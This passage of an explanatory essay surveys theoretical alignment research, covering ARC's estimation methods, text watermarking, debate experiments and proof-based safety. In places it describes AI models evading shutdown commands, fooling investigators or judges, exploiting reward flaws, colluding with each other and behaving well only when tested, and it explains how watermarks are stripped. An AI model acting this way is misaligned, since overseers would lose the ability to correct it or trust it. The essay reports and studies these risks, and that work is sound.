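For a network with n neurons in each layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² and the new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so the new algorithm is faster by a factor of n, up to a constant. The proof covers networks of fixed depth in which each neuron applies a polynomial function, which ReLU is not, and it holds only if ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/n as the networks get wider.

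The experiments did use ReLU. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. The advantage was about a thousandfold with two hidden layers, but with eight the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not seriously tried to optimize it for real hardware.

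The results on rare events matter more for safety. Using about as much computation as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, Wu and colleagues could estimate the probability of events as rare as one in 570,000 with a typical error of under 30 per cent. That many samples would usually include no such event. They also trained a small network using the algorithm's estimates in place of samples, which worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

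None of this applies yet to trained networks. Training can make complicated relationships among many neurons important, and an algorithm that tracks only the simplest statistics will miss them. ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, because every network starts out random. The next step would be to update the explanation after each small change to the weights. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, though not a solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained. A further problem is that real models' inputs come from people rather than from a known distribution.

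ARC has also invited outsiders to improve on its algorithm, offering at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). No final results are available yet. The contest again concerns random networks, so a good entry would not show that the approach extends to trained ones.

### Christiano's bets and the objections to them

Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's work as the most promising single backup. He describes the work as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training it, which he gives less than even odds.

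His evidence for the second bet is that mathematicians have both found and explained thousands of surprising phenomena by hand. If an automatic search can now find much more complex phenomena, he hopes that a similar search can explain them. This is suggestive, but mathematicians tend to work on things they have some hope of explaining, and nobody selects the contents of a neural network for being explainable.

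Christiano estimates about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Including smaller benefits, he thinks a few years of its work might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. These are one person's guesses, from a post also meant to recruit staff, but few research groups state so plainly how likely they are to fail or how soon they might know.

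The most detailed objections come from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans. In ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, his former colleagues recommend his three posts on the subject. One of his main worries is that some facts have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model learns that "Barack" is often followed by "Obama", and an explanation of the model has to accept this as a fact about the world. But the explanation might then also accept "the model behaves well when asked" as a plain fact, which could leave deception undetected.

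A related worry is how to choose what to cover in an explanation with limited space. Ordinary training keeps whatever improves performance. A similar process for finding explanations could leave out a model's reasons for behaving well, because those reasons may make no difference to its performance in training.

Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its plan and now aimed to explain everything a network computes, accepting unexplained facts only about the data. He argues that the fact about "Obama" takes up a tiny part of a model, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method biased towards simple facts would not accept it. For a model with a trillion parameters, he now imagines a single explanation with about a trillion parameters of its own, which would remove the need to choose which behaviours to cover.

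This answer is clearer and easier to test than the one ARC had in 2025. It also makes the task much larger, as Christiano acknowledges, because the difficulty moves to the earlier step of explaining networks at all. Matolcsi replied that he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond in detail. He had also objected that explaining a model does not guarantee the safety of a second AI system that the model builds to do its work. That objection stands, and Christiano agrees that ARC's methods offer no such guarantee.

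ARC also needs a definition of the behaviour it wants to prevent, since its estimator would not directly identify that a model "is trying to take over". Christiano would instead use it to estimate the probability that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, and he expects that probability to jump when a takeover attempt begins. This fails if the model can also fool the investigators, which is the same problem as the diamond problem from 2021. ARC once hoped to deal with it by detecting when a good result came about for the wrong reasons, but *A Mike's-Eye View* says that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined conjecture and that the work is mostly on hold.

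Dmitry Vaintrob, who spent about three months on a work trial at ARC, had a more basic objection. He thought ARC was trying to merge logical proof and statistical estimation, and that these were separate things that only appeared together in some examples. He changed his mind in early 2025 after a conversation with Aaronson about the no-coincidence principle. A circuit might output 0 on every input for a logical reason, such as that it checks cases of a true theorem, or it might output more 1s than 0s for a statistical reason, such as the mix of gates in its last layer. A complete account of surprising circuits would need both kinds of reason.

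Vaintrob still expects any fully general version to fail, because some true statements have no proof and cryptography can hide some structure completely. He advised ARC to spend less effort on universal questions and more on particular systems. The work on random networks is a step in that direction. Trained networks are the next step, and Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest of them to its own standard. He would consider it a huge milestone to explain the ones in AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. ARC still only partly understood one of these networks, which has 432 parameters.

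## Particular tools, and the case for doubt

ARC needs one theory that covers every network, while Aaronson works on separate problems and could succeed on any one without solving the others. His work on a watermark for AI-written text has come closest to reaching ordinary users.

### A watermark in the choice of words

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the system then uses a random number to choose one. In the scheme Aaronson devised at OpenAI in 2022, a pseudorandom function supplies numbers that look random to anyone without a secret key. The function takes the preceding words and gives each candidate a number r between 0 and 1. The system picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the candidate's probability.

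Suppose "rain" has a probability of 0.75 and "snow" 0.25, and the function gives them 0.6 and 0.9. Their scores are about 0.51 and 0.66, so the system writes "snow". Over many sentences it still writes "rain" three times in four, because under this formula each word's chance of being chosen is exactly its probability. The text is therefore as good as it would be without the watermark.

Anyone with the key can recompute the number attached to each word in a document. These numbers average about 0.5 in text from other sources and more in watermarked text. If the model had two equally likely options at each of a hundred words, the average would be about 0.67, which would happen by chance in far fewer than one in a million documents. But if only one continuation makes sense, as in a multiplication table, the model has no choice of words and so can't add a watermark.

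OpenAI never deployed the scheme, partly because it feared that customers would dislike watermarks and leave for a competitor. Google DeepMind put a very similar scheme into Gemini as part of SynthID. According to Aaronson, however, the company has given few people access to the detector, so his fellow professors still cannot use it to check students' essays.

A student can also ask for the essay in French and run it through a translation program, which removes the watermark. Aaronson would like to mark the underlying ideas instead of the words, but later theory suggests a limit to this. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Barak and colleagues (2023) proved that an attacker can remove any watermark if they can tell whether a text is still good and can make small random changes that often leave it good. The attacker changes a phrase, keeps the change if the text is no worse, and repeats. After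 enough steps, the text is close to a random choice among all the good answers, and the watermark is gone. The attacker doesn't need the key or a model as capable as the one that wrote the text.

Some of Aaronson's colleagues in alignment have told him that they want to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, and care much less about term papers. He replies that watermarking raises the deeper question of whether anyone can stamp an AI system so that people will always recognise its output. Still, a watermark is not alignment in the usual sense, because it doesn't change the model's behaviour. It could help people trace what an AI system has written, but it would help least against a capable system trying to hide its work, since such a system would be good at both things the attacker needs to do.

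Two other problems on Aaronson's list are closer to alignment. In one, a developer trains a model to shut down on a secret command and uses cryptography to hide the command, so that even the model could not find it by examining its own weights. The model could still get around the command by wrapping itself in code that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown order, or by training a successor without the command. Aaronson therefore wants a definition of a backdoor that a model could remove only by damaging its own abilities.

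The other problem is how models behave on inputs unlike those in training. In the 1980s, theorists worked out when a program that does well on its training examples will also do well on new examples of the same kind, but they have no comparable theory for examples of a different kind. Aaronson considers this close to the whole alignment problem, since a model that behaves well in tests may do so only because it detects that it is being tested.

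In *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard theorist who has also worked on safety at OpenAI, says he wants models that comply with their instructions robustly and reasonably. He thinks this will take sustained practical work rather than one brilliant idea, whether from a person or an AI scientist. He also argues that understanding a model's internals is neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. If he is right, theory could still contribute particular tools, but it is unlikely to produce a theorem that solves alignment.

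### Do trained models behave as the theorems assume?

The theorems about debate assume that both sides play well and that the judge follows the rules. Trained models may argue badly, and judges may ignore a good argument. In early trials, debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but much less when the judge could see everything. Two studies from 2026 removed that artificial advantage.

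*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people as judges, and more than 40 experiments with AI models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. Each person chose between the two statements, read one debate and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

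After reading a debate, people's accuracy in choosing the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, not a significant change. Debate did better than one-sided advice, but people still chose the wrong statement more than four times in ten. Groups using a weighted vote improved more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

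Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related claims the debaters had not discussed, but the evidence for this is weak. Accuracy on those claims rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, which was far from statistically significant.

Results with AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26 to 78.95 per cent, though the fall was not statistically significant. Both models already answered most questions correctly, so these results are weak evidence of how a judge would do on questions too hard for it. More worryingly, when several similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even when the judges with the correct answer had been more confident. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often.

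Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when debate helps a weak AI judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles with known solutions. A stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. Neither copy had to defend something it thought false. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer alone. They gave equal weight to a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so a judge could not score well by approving everything.

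Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues point out that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

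Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. This matters for training because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for bad reasoning, which does more harm than withholding a reward for a right answer.

The rebuttals made no measurable difference, and almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. This fits poorly with the theory, in which each extra turn lets a debate settle harder questions. But the result may only reflect the limits of current models. Irving told 80,000 Hours that models stop reasoning coherently after a couple of turns of argument, whereas people can debate for hours. If so, current experiments cannot test the long debates that the theorems describe.

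A rival method gave better results than debate in one comparison. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told two models that disagreed about expert-level questions to look for the source of their disagreement and change their minds if persuaded. Weaker judges then chose the correct answer 62.1 per cent of the time, against 49.2 per cent after a standard debate. Debate was invented for the case in which one of the models is lying, but Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that both methods are vulnerable if a model is fundamentally dishonest.

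In all three studies, researchers prompted finished models and did not train them to win debates. But debate is meant as a training method, and training is also when a model would learn to exploit its judge. Carro and colleagues describe two other 2026 studies that did train models this way. Wells and colleagues improved accuracy in mathematics, but their debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found the first evidence that models trained through debate are less likely to exploit flaws in their reward than models given ordinary training with AI feedback.

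Even very good results on accuracy would support only part of the argument for relying on debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, published by AISI's alignment team in 2025, considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The four main claims in this one are that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate means it is mostly honest, that it will not become much less honest once in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors.

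The second claim requires a solution to obfuscated arguments, good human input, and a guarantee that training explores enough different strategies for the model to discover the honest ones that win. The third claim depends on continued training while the agent works. Elasky and colleagues say they tested only a narrower requirement, namely whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal on questions with checkable answers.

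### Can mathematics describe systems this large?

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, pointed out how hard it would be to prove things about large models. A theorem about a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, would be at least 175 gigabytes long, because its statement would have to include the model. Leike still thought that a full solution to alignment might include such proofs.

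The number is less of an obstacle than it sounds. A smaller network might do the same job, and the theorem could then be about that network. Computers can also process very long files, and ARC accepts an explanation as large as the network itself. Finding such a proof would be harder than handling its size, and deciding what it should prove would be harder still.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem of size by proving things about what an AI system does rather than about its weights. Their approach has three parts: a mathematical model of the relevant piece of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks each proposal against both. For example, an AI system that controls the gates of a dam would propose a schedule for opening them, with a proof that the water will stay below a certain level if the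 model of the river is right. A small program would check the proof and reject any schedule without a valid one. Checking the proof is no harder when the network has more parameters.

The difficulty is then in modeling the world. Engineers understand rivers and gates fairly well, but nobody has a trustworthy model of how a conversation will affect a lonely teenager, or of what a company will do with an AI system's business plan. Nobody has defined exactly what would count as safe in such cases either, which is Aaronson's objection again. The approach is most promising for software, because a program has an exact meaning and its specification can often be exact too.

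Anthropic's recent experience supports the doubters on the harder task of explaining the network itself. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team would focus on safety work that could produce results within 18 months, and less on explaining networks fully, which had proved difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Anthropic was already building monitors with such tools but did not yet rely on them as its main defence.

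This is significant evidence, because few groups have better access to large models. It counts less against ARC, whose explanations don't have to be readable by people. But ARC has not yet explained any trained network to its own standard.

### Can theory arrive in time?

People who favour experiments can point to decades of progress in machine learning, made by trying things, measuring the results and keeping what worked. The same approach has made today's chatbots much better behaved than earlier ones. Irving doubts that this record will carry over to superintelligent systems, and told 80,000 Hours that mistakes in alignment are harder to learn from. If a company makes a mistake that leaves its model weak, somebody notices that the model is useless and fixes it. Even if both kinds of failure were equally common, each affecting one generation of models in five, the company might not recover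 from a model that turned against its developers.

Irving also pointed out that companies have tried very hard to stop models from exploiting flaws in their reward, but the models they release still do it. Trial and error has not yet solved this problem, even where failures are visible and do little harm.

Even if experiments are not enough, theory may not be ready. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent much of the 2010s on the mathematics of idealised reasoners. Its best-known result, logical induction, is a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, but it is far too slow for practical use. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and that it would turn to policy and public communication.

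MIRI does not think that experiments will do better. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) says that the expected outcome is human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, and it calls for an aggressive policy response. MIRI changed course because it judged that the mathematics would take too long, which is not evidence that the mathematics was on the wrong track. That difference may not matter much to anyone deciding what to fund now, though.

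Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician formerly associated with MIRI, has continued with her own research programme. The standard theory of a rational learner assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. This assumption cannot hold for a learner much smaller than the world it operates in. Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel to address this problem. It lets a single hypothesis leave part of the world unspecified.

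For example, a learner might discover that every second digit in a sequence is zero but have no idea what produces the others. A standard Bayesian learner has to assign probabilities to those other digits anyway. In Kosoy's theory, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which every second digit is zero, and the learner chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result over that set. The theory is a serious attempt to replace an assumption that real systems violate, but it is still a long way from a method for training a large network.

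There may be very little time for work like this. Irving expects superintelligence within two or three years, though he grants it could take ten. In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI system powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also said that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and that the hope is that AI systems will find a solution themselves.

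Resolution is betting on a version of that hope, in which AI systems speed up theory because a computer can check their proofs, though it admits that no theory nonprofit has yet changed how companies build their largest models. Its main evidence is that in 2026 an AI system disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about a problem he posed in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n.

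The result shows that AI systems can do original mathematics on a question that people have already stated exactly, as Erdős had done for this one eighty years earlier. A few alignment questions, such as ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, are also stated exactly, and automated mathematics could help with those soon. For most of the subject, nobody has chosen the definitions yet, and a computer can confirm that a proof is correct without detecting that the theorem is about the wrong thing. Resolution accepts that its theories will be simplified and that even a formal proof should not give full confidence, so it also plans to test its theories by experiment.

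Irving hopes that the missing definitions are fairly simple. He told 80,000 Hours that few people have looked for them, and that progress could take six months or a year if the mathematics turns out to be shallow. He would like a simple mathematical model in which an AI system repeatedly produces data and trains on it. The model should reproduce some strange effects from recent experiments, such as an AI system that praises dictators after being trained to write insecure code. Researchers could then use it to compare training methods. The model is only a proposal so far, but it is a sensible target because it can be tested against the known effects and would be wrong if it did not reproduce them.

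### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, a conference on alignment theory. As gustaf (2026) records in *Transcript*, Yudkowsky began by saying he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align a superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They discussed Resolution's plans, then spent much of their time on scalable oversight.

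Yudkowsky's best argument against methods like debate is in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He expects sufficiently intelligent systems to be able to reason about each other's code and agree to cooperate, so that two AI systems set against each other would behave as one. The theorems about debate don't protect against this, because they assume that each side is trying to win.

Irving's best answer comes from American politics. As Senate majority leader, Lyndon Johnson could choose when to call a vote, and he waited until enough of his opponents had left the chamber. Robert Moses drafted bills for New York State with clauses that gave him power, and legislators noticed them only after the bills had passed. Irving told 80,000 Hours that an equally skilled opponent could have exposed either trick at once. He added that during training, developers can alter an AI system and watch it far more closely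 than anyone could watch Johnson.

This is a good reply to the worry that a superhuman AI system will fool its judge, but a weaker one to the worry that two systems will collude. A second Moses would have exposed the first only if he had something to gain. Debate training gives each system something to gain, since one wins when the other loses. No current experiment can test whether that incentive would still prevent collusion between systems that understand the game better than the people training them.

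The two men also differ over how exact the training has to be. Irving hopes that a roughly good model will correct small errors as it helps to train its successors. He acknowledged in the interview that developers might have to hit a precise target, "in which case we're not going to make ...". Yudkowsky has long believed that such precision is necessary.
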